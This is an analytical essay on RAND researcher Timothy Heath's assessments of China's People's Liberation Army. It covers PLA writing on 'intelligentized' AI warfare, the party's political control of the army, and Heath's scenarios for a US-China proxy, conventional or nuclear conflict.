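# Timothy R. Heath on China's Military and "Intelligentized" Warfare

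## Timothy Heath and the Chinese concept of intelligentized warfare

Timothy R. Heath is an American researcher at RAND, a nonprofit that does much of its research for the US government. He specializes in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which formally belong to the Chinese Communist Party. PLA writers expect artificial intelligence to change how armies fight, a change they call "intelligentized" warfare. Heath doubts that the PLA can fight well with advanced weapons of any kind, as he argued in a 2025 paper on its combat readiness. His doubts apply to the PLA's AI plans because they concern the people and institutions that would have to use the technology.

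Before joining RAND, Heath spent over fifteen years in government researching Chinese military and political affairs, according to *Timothy R. Heath, Ph.D*, a biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a congressional advisory body. For five of those years he was senior analyst of the China Strategic Focus Group at US Pacific Command, the headquarters then responsible for American forces in Asia and the Pacific. An earlier USCC biography, *Timothy Heath*, dates his move to RAND to October 2014. He has testified before the USCC several times, is fluent in Mandarin, and holds a doctorate in political science.

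Very little of Heath's published work is about AI. His RAND publication page, *Timothy R. Heath*, lists 64 titles from 2015 to 2026, on subjects from Taiwan's defenses to China's water supply. The only title that names AI belongs to a 2025 piece on whether adopting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any intellectual task that people can do, could start a civil war in the United States. A report can discuss AI without naming it in the title, as one by Heath and seven colleagues did in 2023. Still, no title on the list mentions intelligentized warfare, and the list doesn't include RAND's 2026 paper on PLA views of AI. Readers interested in the concept have to rely mostly on other scholars who read the same Chinese military press.

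### Reading what the PLA tells itself

Heath works largely from Chinese documents: party speeches, regulations, white papers, military textbooks and the army's newspaper. In *Gaining Victory in Systems Warfare*, Cozad, Engstrom and colleagues (2023) explain at length how researchers can infer intentions from such texts. Heath is the fourth of that report's eight authors, so the method is not his alone.

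The team gave the most weight to what PLA officers write for other PLA officers, and the least to messages aimed at foreigners. It also looked for complaints that persisted, since one that senior leaders repeat for a decade and address with new regulations and money probably points to something real, while a single mention in a newspaper means little. The team did not treat new regulations and exercises as evidence of improvement in themselves. The PLA issued training outlines in 2002, 2009 and 2018, each calling for more realistic training, and Cozad and colleagues take the repetition as a sign that the earlier attempts had not solved the problem.

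This analysis has weaknesses, several of which Heath and his coauthors acknowledge. PLA newspapers complain of "formalism" and "bureaucratism" in training without describing what anyone did wrong, so readers can easily interpret the complaints to fit their own biases. *PLA Daily* is also the party's main means of telling soldiers what to care about, so a burst of criticism there may reflect a leadership campaign as much as the size of the problem. The inference from capability to intention is weaker still, because authoritative PLA sources say almost nothing about how the military balance affects a decision to go to war. Heath and his coauthors therefore label their view that the PLA's progress shapes its leaders' willingness to use force as an assumption, and they note that the cases behind it are few and mostly involve threats, not fighting.

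### Three stages of war

Iida's 2022 paper for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, describes how PLA theorists divide modern war into three stages. In the first, mechanized war, armies win by physical destruction, using tanks, aircraft, ships and explosives. In the second, which the PLA calls informatization, militaries build their forces around information technology and networks so that the services can fight together and can paralyze an enemy's chain of command without first wearing down its troops. In the third, intelligentization, AI and automation support sensing, decisions and weapons.

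China's government made "informatized local wars" the basis of its planning in a 2015 white paper. It did not add that intelligentized warfare was "on the horizon" until the 2019 edition.

Chinese writers disagree about how sharply intelligentized warfare will break from informatized warfare. Li Shijiang and two co-authors, from the PLA's National Defense University, compare AI to gunpowder and the steam engine. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing, of the army's infantry college, call intelligentized war the highest form of informatized war. If Ren and Jing are right, an army cannot skip informatization, because AI will need the networks and shared data that informatization was supposed to provide. Any failure to provide them would also hamper intelligentized warfare.

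For CNA, another American research organization, Pollpeter and Kerrigan surveyed 52 Chinese articles published between October 2017 and December 2020 and found that most of the writers never define "intelligentized warfare." The writers stress the same ingredients (data, algorithms and computing power) and expect AI to appear in every military application. Most want humans to stay in command, above all of strategy, with only limited control over machines at the tactical level. This confidence in people comes partly from the Maoist doctrine that humans decide wars. A minority expect machines to replace humans completely because they think future combat will be too fast and complicated for people.

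Yuan Yun and two colleagues at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, whose article Iida summarizes, would let AI choose targets and authorize attacks in tactical actions such as air, missile and network defense, because human reactions are too slow. But they say humans should command directly when a tactical action is politically sensitive. They would also give AI part of the work of planning a campaign, including some target selection and resource allocation. People would still make decisions about when to start and end combat, and about weapons that can kill on a large scale.

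These published opinions of officers and academics show what the PLA's thinkers want but are poor evidence of what its units have. The official textbooks seem to favor control from the top. In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, a short article on the 2020 edition of the National Defense University's strategy textbook, Mayer (2025) finds that the book presents AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions, with little interest in giving junior officers more freedom.

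### Systems warfare, with a ship as the target

Systems warfare links informatization to AI. It is the PLA's view of modern war as a contest between whole networks of sensors, command, weapons and supply. Cozad and colleagues trace it to the shock of watching the United States fight. Before the 1991 Gulf War, PLA commentators predicted that Iraq's large, experienced army would give the Americans serious trouble. A 38-day air campaign then cut that army's strength by about half and destroyed 80 percent of Iraq's command network. In 1999, NATO won the Kosovo war largely from the air. The two wars led PLA strategists to abandon "annihilation warfare," the gradual destruction of enemy troops and equipment, and to begin writing about finding the few points whose loss would make the enemy's whole system fail. They made information systems the first target. One PLA author calls attacking them cheap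 and effective, a judgment the RAND team finds questionable.

A PLA text from 2015 describes such a system as a loop with four links: sense, decide, attack and evaluate. To see where AI would fit, suppose a US destroyer is moving through the Philippine Sea. A satellite, a high-altitude drone and a listening station each pick up a trace of it, perhaps a smudge on a radar image or a burst of radio. Analysts have to find those traces among everything else on the ocean, which image-recognition software can do much faster than people can. Next, someone has to work out that the three traces belong to one ship, that it is a warship and not a tanker, and where it is heading. AI could also speed up this step, called data fusion. A commander then picks a weapon and a unit to fire it, while software ranks the options and simulates each one. AI does almost nothing to shorten the missile's flight time.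 Afterwards the sensors scan the area again, and software compares the images so that the commander can decide whether to fire a second time.

The ship keeps moving throughout, and at 30 knots it covers about 50 nautical miles in 101 minutes and six in 12 minutes. Those two intervals come from estimates in a 2013 PLA textbook of how long American forces took to strike a target after detecting it: three days in the 1991 Gulf War, 101 minutes over Kosovo, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001, 12 in Iraq in 2003, and about three in Libya in 2011. The figures are the PLA's own and may be rough, but they show the standard its officers think they have to meet.

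PLA naval writers especially worry about this problem because the US Navy has been planning to spread its firepower over more ships, farther apart. These writers say a dispersed fleet could overwhelm Chinese sensors and slow Chinese commanders. Two of them, Yi Liang and Lu Yang, recommend better satellites, long-range drones and data fusion so that the PLA could quickly target every ship in a region. Others concede that the PLA lags in fusing and transmitting data, and suggest buying off-the-shelf algorithms from commercial firms to catch up.

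Waiting for human approval would probably still cause a delay. Firing on an American warship is about as politically sensitive as a tactical act can be, so under Yuan's rule a person would still have to approve it. AI could get the request to that person sooner but could not speed up the decision.

Only a small part of the 2023 report is about AI. In the chapter on systems warfare, Cozad and colleagues quote a PLA researcher who describes computers that propose plans, simulate them and help the commander choose the best. They remark that such capabilities were well beyond the PLA at the time. Most of the other material on AI covers how the PLA interprets American programs. Chinese authors feared that swarms of small drones would overwhelm their air defenses, and that drones flying alongside a stealth aircraft would extend its reach while it stayed hidden. The RAND team tentatively infers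 from such articles that the PLA believes operational decisions in war will increasingly be made with AI's help.

The team also writes that systems warfare pushes planning down to lower levels and needs officers who understand what their superiors want, put together the right mix of forces, and trust other services to do their part. A PLA text on joint command warns against both refusing to trust machines and trusting them so much that commanders centralize everything around a model's predictions.

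### How the PLA grades itself

In a 2017 speech, Xi Jinping, who leads the party and chairs the Central Military Commission that commands the PLA, listed the military questions he thinks about most. They were whether the armed forces will always follow the party, whether they can mobilize, fight and win, and whether their officers can lead troops in battle. Cozad and colleagues turn these into four themes of self-assessment: political reliability, mobilization, fighting and winning wars, and leadership and command. They point out that American assessments of the military balance hardly ever consider the first two.

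Political reliability covers loyalty, corruption and the will to fight. Xi's anti-corruption campaign targeted two former vice chairmen of the Central Military Commission, Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou, and in 2016 the PLA held a special conference on eliminating their influence. Two of the senior officers who took part later faced corruption charges.

Mobilization means turning civilian resources into military strength. China has had a mobilization law since 2010, but in 2019 a mobilization official complained that military and civilian bodies gather data in incompatible forms and have no way to share it. Another PLA writer said that the people who would command mobilization were not properly connected to the theater commands, the regional headquarters that would run a war.

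The authors' category of fighting and winning covers systems warfare, cooperation between the services, and training. Data are a problem here too. A 2015 PLA book on targeting described information systems built separately, with "everyone going it alone" and poor compatibility. If data are the foundation of intelligentized war, as the writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey insist, the PLA was starting from a weak position, though the complaint is now more than a decade old.

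The PLA uses its harshest language to criticize leadership and command. The slogan "Five Incapables" describes officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops, or deal with the unexpected. For example, a 2020 article in the air force's newspaper described an exercise in which a unit under attack stayed in its control tower and did not know how to disperse or hide its aircraft in time, infuriating the base commander.

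The "Two Incompatibles," an older slogan from 2006, means that the abilities of the PLA as a whole fall short of what it needs to win a local war under informatized conditions or carry out its other assigned missions. The analyst Dennis Blasko, whom the RAND team cites, counted more than 550 discussions of these and three similar slogans in *PLA Daily* by 2019.

Cozad and colleagues conclude that the PLA sees itself as the weaker side in the balance with the United States. Its leaders recognize that their weapons have improved a great deal, but they see too little progress in informatization and in making the whole system work together. They are measuring themselves against the US military, which is a demanding benchmark. Cozad and colleagues also warn against overstating how widespread the "Five Incapables" are.

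They also say that they did not independently check whether the self-assessments are accurate. Armies misjudge themselves and others, as PLA commentators did over Iraq and as the Pentagon did in 1990, when it overrated a Soviet military that was about to collapse. So the report is fairly good evidence about the confidence of China's leaders, which the team expects to make Xi more hesitant to use force, but much weaker evidence about how PLA units would perform. The report is also dated, because the team finished its research in December 2021, before most of the recent advances in AI.

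## Heath's case that China's military is built to keep the party in power

China last fought a war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam and suffered heavy losses. *China's Lack of Military Experience Might Cost It in a Real Fight* (The National Interest, 2018) quotes at length from Heath's 2018 RAND commentary on that war. The party's political purges before the invasion had weakened the PLA. Infantrymen could not read maps, and artillery crews missed because they did not know how to calculate firing distances. The PLA fell back on human-wave assaults, which take little skill. By 2018 the last few soldiers with combat experience were close to retirement, and Heath thought it unclear whether the PLA could use its new high-tech arsenal.

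But Heath did not think inexperience would decide a war. In 1943 the German army routed inexperienced American troops at Kasserine Pass in North Africa, but the United States had the resources, the training system and the ability to correct its mistakes that it needed to recover. Iraq's army had fought Iran for eight years, yet in 1991 it lost to a less experienced coalition with better equipment and training. Heath concluded that China might win a first battle against the United States under ideal conditions, and that the quality of its command and training could matter if the war dragged on. He expected economic strength, political cohesion and national resolve to decide a long war.

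If a good army can learn from its defeats, inexperience is only a modest reason to doubt the PLA. Heath's later argument is more serious because it concerns whether the PLA can learn at all. On the podcast Secrets and Spies in 2025, he said this view was fairly new for him. For about 20 years he had described the PLA as a near-peer of the US military, as most analysts do, but his doubts grew as he looked into its politics.

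### The purpose of the PLA

*The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness* (Heath, 2025) starts from the idea that a military organized for one purpose will be bad at others. A government that fears its own generals will promote loyal officers over able ones, split command so that no officer can act alone, and keep decisions at the top. Political scientists call such measures coup-proofing. They protect the rulers but leave weaker officers in charge of units that coordinate badly and wait for orders. Heath cites research on wars between states from 1967 to 1999 to support the claim that armies fight worse the more their rulers coup-proof them.

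Before 1949 the PLA hardly faced this trade-off. The party was fighting a civil war and a Japanese invasion, and it could not take power without an army that could win battles. After the Korean War, in Heath's account, the main dangers to the party came from inside China, and the PLA became the force that dealt with them. It stopped the fighting between factions during the Cultural Revolution and crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989. Dealing with internal threats weakened its fighting ability, as the invasion of Vietnam showed.

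China's official defense budget rose from about $22 billion in 2003 to $231 billion in 2024, although its leaders have said since the 1980s that they see little risk of a major war. Heath thinks the buildup serves the party's survival at home, while many analysts attribute it to Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. The party now stays in power largely by delivering growth and national pride, and a modern military can help with both without being able to beat the United States. The PLA protects shipping lanes and evacuates Chinese workers from trouble abroad, and state media celebrate its aircraft carriers and stealth jets.

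Heath argues against the Taiwan explanation by saying that the party has ruled for more than 70 years without the island, and that its leaders rarely mention it when they list the threats to their rule. They have not made the speeches or run the propaganda campaigns that usually come before a war. He also can find no published Chinese study of how to defeat American forces or occupy the island, and concludes that the PLA has made "little to no preparation" for a war over Taiwan.

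The claim about preparation goes too far. In *Is China Prepared for War?* (2024), his testimony to the USCC, Heath said that the PLA had focused its preparations on a war with Taiwan since at least the early 1990s. On Secrets and Spies he said that evidence of such training appears every day. He accepts that a classified war plan probably exists, and he blames the lack of published studies on political sensitivity. That lack suggests a taboo, but if officers cannot write openly about the subject, it is weak evidence that nobody in the PLA has done the work.

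Heath extended this argument in his essay *China's National Security* (November 2025). He writes that a civilian-led National Security Commission has taken over managing external dangers since 2013 and that the PLA now plays a supporting role. He concludes that combat readiness ranks below "non-war" tasks such as patrols, disaster relief and shows of force. But a 2013 PLA strategy textbook that he quotes in support calls winning wars the military's core duty and says it should also attend to non-war activities. The ranking is Heath's interpretation, and he cites his own earlier paper for it.

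### Commissars, committees and political study

An army whose first job is to protect the party must be loyal to it, and the party enforces that loyalty through people inside every unit. The best known is the political commissar, an officer with political training who shares command equally with the unit's commander. According to Heath, the commissar can veto the commander's decisions, and Chinese media have reported that some commissars did not know how to issue commands and others were not fit enough to serve at the front.

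Heath compares China, where commissars and commanders still share equal command, with the Soviet Union. Stalin entered the Second World War with a similar system, found that it impaired his army, and put the commissars under the commanders. Soviet forces fought better after 1942, but so much else in the army changed in those years that the case can't show how much the commissars had mattered. Still, a communist ruler fighting for survival thought equal command too dangerous to keep.

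Party committees are the second check on a commander. Each committee is made up of a unit's key decision-makers and must approve all the unit's important decisions. The system runs from the Central Military Commission down to party branches in platoons. In Heath's best example, the commander of a submarine that malfunctioned underwater sought the committee's approval before surfacing. In another, a commander asked a committee whether his ship should rescue stranded fishermen. Neither vessel was in combat, so the cases are not evidence of how committees behave in battle. But a captain who asks for permission to surface a faulty submarine is not used to deciding alone, and Heath doubts that such a system rewards initiative in wartime.

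Political departments carry out the commissars' and committees' instructions on propaganda, security and personnel. Political officers control promotions, so an ambitious officer has good reason not to annoy them. Someone who acts against guidance from above may have to confess before the party committee in a "struggle session."

Heath also cites the time that troops spend on political study, though his figures have changed. The January 2025 version of the paper said up to 40 percent of training time in one place and a quarter to a third in another, relying on an article in *The Economist*. The March 2025 version follows the PLA's own regulation, which requires 40 percent for enlistees and 20 to 30 percent for other units. That regulation appeared online in 2015, and what units do may differ from what it requires. Heath's later writing still says that military personnel spend "up to 40 percent"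 of their training time this way, which is correct as a maximum, but readers could easily take it for the norm.

PLA spokespeople say that political work should be "war oriented" and raise combat effectiveness. Heath gives this little weight because every version of the political work regulations since 1930 has included a promise of better combat readiness. He notes that the leadership's criticisms of the PLA's abilities are also long-standing. Hu Jintao was already making them in 2006, and Xi has continued. Heath thinks leaders who urgently wanted an army ready for war would not have tolerated such slow progress for 20 years.

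### Two kinds of military

In the 2025 paper, Heath sums up the evidence by comparing two kinds of military in six areas. He calls them political militaries and warfighting militaries in a January 2026 essay for the website Lawfare, *The Chinese Military Is Built for Politics, Not Fighting Wars*. He puts the United States and Israel in the small warfighting group and most of the world's armed forces, including China's, in the political one.

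| Area | Political military | Warfighting military | Heath's evidence on the PLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | Values loyalty and tolerates corruption | Values competence and promotes on merit | Political officers and party committees manage promotions; fraud includes defective weapons and false training records |
| Command | Keeps control at the top | Delegates | Reforms began more than a decade after Hu Jintao ordered the services to fight as a joint force |
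| Training | Indoctrinates troops and stages demonstrations | Trains hard and realistically | Many exercises follow a script and attract heavy media coverage |
| Research | Studies ideology | Studies combat | Between a third and a half of the work of the PLA's leading think tank concerns politics and ideology |
| Operations | Runs non-war missions that make the government look good | Fights to achieve security goals | The PLA has avoided combat since 1979 |
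| Armaments | Buys for prestige and non-war use | Buys for combat | Mixed |

The row on research is weaker than some others. Its figure means that at least half of the think tank's work is not about politics. Heath's only source for the figure is a web page about one journal, and he doesn't say how much political content would be normal in another country.

Heath finds that China's armaments fit both a military built for war and one built to keep the party in power, and he calls the evidence "ambiguous." China's missiles deter other countries and would also be useful in a war. Its aircraft carriers would be less useful against the United States or Taiwan and are better suited to prestige and to patrols in the Indian Ocean. His strongest point is that the PLA had not built many of the dedicated landing ships it would need to conquer Taiwan. Soon after the paper came out, however, satellite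 images showed new Chinese barges that could unload vehicles onto a beach. Heath agreed on Secrets and Spies that the barges had an obvious military purpose, though he called them slow and vulnerable and suspected they had a civilian use as well. He thinks the party wants the option of taking Taiwan, most likely after the United States has given up defending it.

Heath relies on the other five areas to judge what the PLA's weapons are for. He says those areas make the hardware look best suited to deterrence and non-war missions. That is reasonable, but it means the weapons do not independently support his thesis.

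Heath accepts that political armies can be effective. Guerrillas such as the Taliban can fight well on conviction because ambushes and raids take less technical skill than coordinating ships, aircraft and guided missiles. The Soviet, German and Japanese armies of the Second World War combined ideology with professional skill, and their leaders took care to balance the two. He thinks politics does the most damage to conventional forces that face a warfighting military with advanced weapons. Such weapons are very hard to use well and reach their potential only with good logistics, supporting institutions and highly skilled troops.

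### How a turn toward war would look

Heath has described what would count as evidence against his view. In his 2024 testimony, he distinguished military preparedness from national war preparation. Any military maintains preparedness by buying weapons, recruiting, training and planning, whether or not its leaders expect a war. National war preparation means changing policy outside the military, in areas such as industry, diplomacy and medicine, to make combat operations easier. Full mobilization goes further by moving people and resources into the war effort, for example through conscription. Heath found ample preparedness in China, little national war preparation and no mobilization.

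Heath pointed out that Chinese hospitals seemed ready for earthquakes at most and had little capacity for mass casualties. The bodies responsible for mobilization were short of staff and compatible data. Party officials still earned promotion for economic growth and social stability. China had been storing oil, but its 300 to 400 million barrels were close to the 364 million in the US strategic reserve.

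His comparison of military spending is less useful. He estimates that China spent under 2 percent of its gross domestic product on defense, compared with 50 to 70 percent for the main powers in the Second World War, around 6 percent for the United States during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and 6 to 9 percent for Russia during its war in Ukraine. All those countries were already fighting, so the comparison confirms that China is at peace but doesn't show what a country spends in the years before it attacks.

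If China were turning toward war, Heath would expect its top leader to announce that the country's security environment was no longer benign and to put war ahead of economic development. The leader would then have to purge opponents, saturate the media with talk of sacrifice and try to isolate the enemy diplomatically. China took similar steps against Vietnam from about 1976, three years before it invaded. Heath also recommends watching for a surge of Chinese films and novels about war with the United States. These signs might reveal a change of intention, but he warned that once the politics had changed, the practical preparations could go quickly and the timing of an attack would be very hard to predict.

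In the Lawfare essay, Heath lists the changes he would expect inside the PLA. The party would demote or remove the commissars and abolish the party committees or restrict their authority. It would replace political study with realistic training, promote officers on merit and encourage them to take risks. It would probably also provoke a small clash with a neighbor to test the reformed army before fighting the United States. The party has a strong reason to avoid all this, because a capable army with little loyalty could turn against it. Heath thinks Beijing could deter Washington much more easily with nuclear weapons.

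By Heath's criteria, the PLA would still be a political military even if it considerably improved its missiles, joint exercises and technical training, as long as it kept the commissars in their current role. His criteria are more useful for detecting a change in the party's priorities than for measuring how dangerous the PLA has become.

### What the argument implies for AI

Heath doesn't discuss military AI in the 2024 testimony, the argument of the 2025 paper, the November 2025 essay, the Lawfare essay or the Secrets and Spies interview. He did not work on RAND's paper on PLA views of AI, for which Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles.

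Heath's essay *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (2025), written for Small Wars Journal, is about AGI's effect on jobs. Heath borrows a theory from the political scientist Peter Turchin, who argues that states tend to break down when most people's living standards stagnate and educated people far outnumber the good positions open to them. AGI could replace lawyers, analysts and programmers, who in their frustration could become leaders of a discontented public. Heath considers democracies especially vulnerable because they are less willing to use repression. He mentions China's unemployed graduates and its limits on college places, but not its military.

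Any conclusion about AI in the PLA is therefore an inference from Heath's argument. One inference, which combines the two halves of his work, is that if AI put many educated Chinese people out of work, the party would have more unrest to fear and would demand even more loyalty from the PLA.

His argument also implies that buying AI systems would not make the PLA good at using them. Soldiers who spend a fifth or more of their training time on politics have less time to learn complicated equipment. Software trained on false exercise records would be trained on results better than those achieved in the field. Recruitment could also be a problem. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not 10 Feet Tall* reports that two other RAND researchers, Mark Cozad and Jennie Wenger, found the PLA struggling to attract top talent from China's best universities.

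Speed is another difficulty, because human approval would take even longer if the commander needed the agreement of the commissar and perhaps the committee. The party could avoid this delay by approving rules in advance and letting commanders or machines act within them. But that would be a form of delegation, which Heath thinks the party resists.

The party could have these priorities and still adopt AI. In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Meia Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research organization, discusses AI-enabled command as a way to overcome potential disloyalty. A leader who distrusts his officers might prefer software that lets headquarters watch them and decide for them. Nouwens also warns that such a system would make escalation more likely, partly because others would not understand how the PLA was reaching its decisions.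 If Heath is right about the party's priorities, the PLA will probably adopt AI fastest where it strengthens control from above or looks impressive on parade, and slowest where it would give junior officers more freedom. The interest in faster centralized decisions in the 2020 strategy textbook that Mayer studied fits that pattern.

Heath's own account of Chinese missiles exposes a weak point in this chain of inference. In the Lawfare essay, he says it is almost irrelevant that China's military operates them, since any country with as many anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles would pose the same threat to American forces near its coast. Some AI systems may, like those missiles, work without requiring much of the troops, in which case the PLA's politics would matter less than he thinks. Others will need accurate data, constant maintenance and officers who can tell when the software is wrong,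 and the commissars and committees would be a serious handicap in using them.

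## How Heath thinks rivalry with the United States could turn violent

Heath has doubts about the PLA, but he still considers a war with the United States possible. In *The Return of Great Power War* (2022), he and his colleagues Kristen Gunness and Tristan Finazzo described how such a war might spread across the world. They imagined a China close to replacing the United States as the leading global power. Heath now thinks China is in decline and a large conventional war is unlikely. If the rivalry turns violent, he expects China to fight mostly through other countries and armed groups.

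### Two scenarios for a worldwide war

Heath, Gunness and Finazzo asked how China and the United States would fight over leadership of the international order, a conflict they call "systemic." Most war games about the two countries concern Taiwan. The three researchers drew on trends in warfare and geopolitics, the behavior of earlier great powers and the history of wars between states, according to RAND, which published their report and describes part of the method as "research-grounded speculation."

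The fighting starts as a low-intensity conflict. Washington and Beijing each back partner governments and nonstate groups in many regions for many years. Supporting these partners while also dealing with transnational threats strains both militaries. Neither side wins, and eventually one of them tires of the stalemate and tries to end it by force.

A high-intensity war follows, in which each country tries to destroy the other's ability to fight. China might fire missiles at targets throughout the Indo-Pacific to shatter American military power there. The authors think both governments would find it hard not to escalate, even if they began with modest aims, because each wants to dominate the other. The authors see an extremely high risk that the war would reach "the most destructive levels." It would end only when one side accepted a subordinate position.

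In a January 2023 talk, summarized in NSI's *The Return of Great Power War* (2023), Heath said that China would be pursuing regional hegemony in the low-intensity conflict. In the high-intensity war, it would be fighting for national survival, and both countries would have to mobilize their politics, economies and industries. The larger war would be so hard to stop partly because a government can give up a bid for influence much more easily than it can accept its own destruction.

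The authors consider the low-intensity conflict more likely. They advise American planners to prepare for a series of linked clashes in different places and to protect the narrow sea passages in the Middle East and along the Indian Ocean.

RAND lists cyber operations among the cheaper, less risky methods that the PLA might favor in a high-intensity war, along with long-range precision strikes and support for irregular forces. Its summary also mentions fighting in outer space, but not AI or unmanned systems. Drones would suit an army looking for cheap weapons to use or to give to its partners. *Introduction*, an essay on modern warfare from the Washington research organization CSIS, cites their widespread use in Ukraine as a genuinely new development. Still, impatience and the wish to dominate drive the escalation in these scenarios. AI might speed up the attacks, but it wouldn't change the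 two governments' reasons for launching them.

### From a rising China to a declining one

The idea of a China near global primacy came from an earlier study, *China's Quest for Global Primacy* (2021), in which Heath, Grossman and Clark described a strategy they thought Beijing might follow to outcompete the United States. They knew of no official Chinese document that set out such a strategy, so they built theirs from party and government writings, and they warned readers not to take it as a prediction.

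In their version, China succeeds if, by mid-century, it has avoided war with the United States and become the leading power across much of Eurasia, the Middle East and Africa. It would lead mainly through money, diplomacy and security assistance to client states, with only a modest military presence overseas. The United States would remain powerful but accept China's authority. The PLA would contribute mainly by making a war in Asia too risky for Washington to contemplate.

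This strategy could lead to proxy wars, because a country that protects clients may have to fight for them. Heath and colleagues suggested, for example, that forces backed by China and the United States could clash in the Middle East because Beijing had courted Iran. They also thought China had good reason to put off settling Taiwan's status until it had won the wider competition.

China and the United States were feuding over technology, yet China still needed American technology to upgrade its industries. The Chinese strategy that Heath and his coauthors posited would draw Asian countries into a technological order led by China. They recommended that the United States invest in a technologically advanced future force. But they expected domestic strength to decide the outcome, with the advantage going to whichever country built the more innovative and prosperous economy, the better-governed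 society and the more durable politics. They did not analyze those domestic factors in depth, so their report is more useful for understanding what China might want than for judging whether it could succeed.

Heath's own view of China's prospects has since become much more pessimistic. The team finished its research in August 2020, when China's economy was still gaining on America's. Heath said on Secrets and Spies in 2025 that China's economy had peaked in 2021 at about 75 percent of the size of the US economy and had since fallen to about 66 percent. In his 2025 paper on combat readiness, he wrote that China had probably entered a decline from which it would not recover. He pointed to a shrinking labor force, an inefficient state sector, premature deindustrialization, severe inequality and corruption that Xi's campaigns had hardly reduced. The 2021 report had listed some of these problems,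 but as weaknesses that China could address.

The 2022 war scenarios assumed a rising China, so they are not evidence of the same change. Heath gave his talk about them on January 11, 2023. Two days later, in *Could Beijing Risk a Diversionary War Against Taiwan?* (2023), he described China's strategic situation as deteriorating. A month before the talk, in *Is China Planning to Attack Taiwan?* (2022), he had concluded from the available evidence that China was not planning an attack. He still considers a systemic war possible but unlikely.

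In 2023, Heath and two other RAND researchers extended the argument to the United States. RAND's *U.S.-China Rivalry in a Neomedieval World*, which summarizes their report, describes the world since about 2000 as a mix of modern life with weakening states, fragmenting societies, imbalanced economies, pervasive threats and the "informalization" of warfare. By this Heath means that mercenaries, militias and other irregular forces do more of the fighting, as they did before the industrial age. On Secrets and Spies, he gave the example of Russia, whose government says it is fighting for the country's survival but pays large bonuses to recruit poor people and foreigners because it is afraid to conscript more widely.

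If neither government can count on its citizens to fight, neither can easily wage the mass war of the high-intensity scenario. In its 2024 account of the study, reposted by Soldier Systems, RAND predicts a long, low-intensity conflict with occasional clashes. This is close to the first stage of the 2022 scenarios, but in the newer work the weakness of both states makes the second stage less likely. Even so, Heath wrote in *Not-So-Great Powers*, his 2023 essay on the report for 19FortyFive, that the change of era might be more dangerous than a change in which country leads, because weak states would face more hazards with fewer resources.

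Heath's use of history is inconsistent here. He has told leaders to be skeptical of advice that relies on the Cold War or the world wars, but he used the Cold War as a case study in his January 2023 talk. On the podcast and in his 2026 Lawfare essay, he again argued that a war between the United States and China would spread around the world because earlier great-power wars did. If states have changed so much that the old wars are a poor guide to how the two countries will compete, those wars may also be a poor guide to how they would fight.

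Heath has continued to expect proxy conflict through all these changes, but for different reasons. In 2021, he thought China might fight through proxies because it was ambitious and had clients to protect. By 2025, he thought it would do so because its army was organized to keep the party in power and would probably lose a direct fight.

### Arming other countries' enemies

In the 2025 paper, Heath suggests that a hostile China could arm Iran, North Korea, Russia and violent nonstate groups, and send PLA personnel mainly as trainers and technical advisers. The United States would then have to spend heavily to defend its allies or lose credibility by abandoning them, while China would spend far less. Heath sees China's aid to Russia during the war in Ukraine as a possible step in this direction.

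On Secrets and Spies, Heath expected the struggle to begin with sanctions and other economic punishment, propaganda, cyberattacks and diplomatic pressure. He thought China might also give money and guns to Mexican cartels to cause trouble near the American border. If China's leaders thought a systemic war was coming, he expected they would build intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads that could hit the United States, and perhaps attack the Panama Canal.

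Heath argues that this approach suits both countries' records. The US military has done much better against conventional armies than in unconventional wars, and the Chinese Communist Party has a history of success with irregular warfare. It would also spare the PLA from fighting far from home. In the Lawfare essay, he notes that China's only overseas military base is in Djibouti, so its forces abroad would be exposed to American submarines and strikes from allied bases.

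China would have limited control over such a campaign. Heath says that China, Russia and Iran have different interests and have not promised to fight for one another. A partner could take Chinese weapons and start a war that Beijing did not want. The United States might also treat the fighting as a direct conflict with China, especially if the weapons went to cartels on its own border. The 2022 report warned that either side might lose patience with an inconclusive proxy conflict and escalate. Heath's 2025 paper presents indirect war as the option better suited to China's weaknesses, but does not explain how Beijing would avoid such escalation.

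### Whether nuclear weapons can replace army reform

Heath writes in the Lawfare essay that China could rely on nuclear weapons to prevent escalation to a conventional war. These weapons can frighten an opponent without requiring reforms that would loosen the party's control of its army.

His example is Saddam Hussein, whose army the United States routed in 1991 and 2003. Iraq could never have built a conventional force to match the American one. Heath thinks Saddam should instead have built the nuclear weapons that Washington wrongly accused him of having. The prospect of a nuclear war in the Middle East might have persuaded American leaders not to invade. He argues that North Korea and Russia have learned this lesson and now rely on nuclear weapons to make up for poor conventional forces.

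He sees the same logic in China's nuclear buildup. He writes that China has doubled its arsenal in five years, and that the US government expects it to have 1,000 warheads by 2030. CSIS says the doubling took a decade, but also expects the arsenal to double again by 2030. Heath noted in November 2025 that nuclear deterrence is still the PLA's job, even though civilians have taken over much of the management of external threats.

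The size of the buildup does not show that China is substituting warheads for army reform. Heath cites no Chinese leader or document that gives this reason. A government planning to fight a conventional war over Taiwan would also want more nuclear weapons, to deter the United States from intervening or using its own. And China has not economized on the rest of its forces, since by Heath's figures its defense budget reached $249 billion in 2025.

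The comparison with Saddam is also limited because he would have been threatening nuclear war to stop an invasion of his own country, when he had little left to lose. China would be making the threat to keep the United States from defending Taiwan, and the United States could retaliate with a large arsenal. Heath said on the podcast that China's leaders do not want Taiwan badly enough to risk nuclear annihilation. If American leaders agree, they may doubt a Chinese nuclear threat over the island.

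A weak conventional force could make nuclear escalation more likely once a war had begun. Suppose the PLA did well near Taiwan and then began to lose elsewhere, as Heath expects it would in a long war. If its conventional forces were weak, China's leaders would be less able to counterattack or send reinforcements, and would sooner have to choose between accepting defeat and threatening to use nuclear weapons. Heath also says that large wars are nearly the most important reason governments are overthrown, especially in the developing world. A party that expected defeat to end its rule would have a strong reason to risk nuclear escalation.

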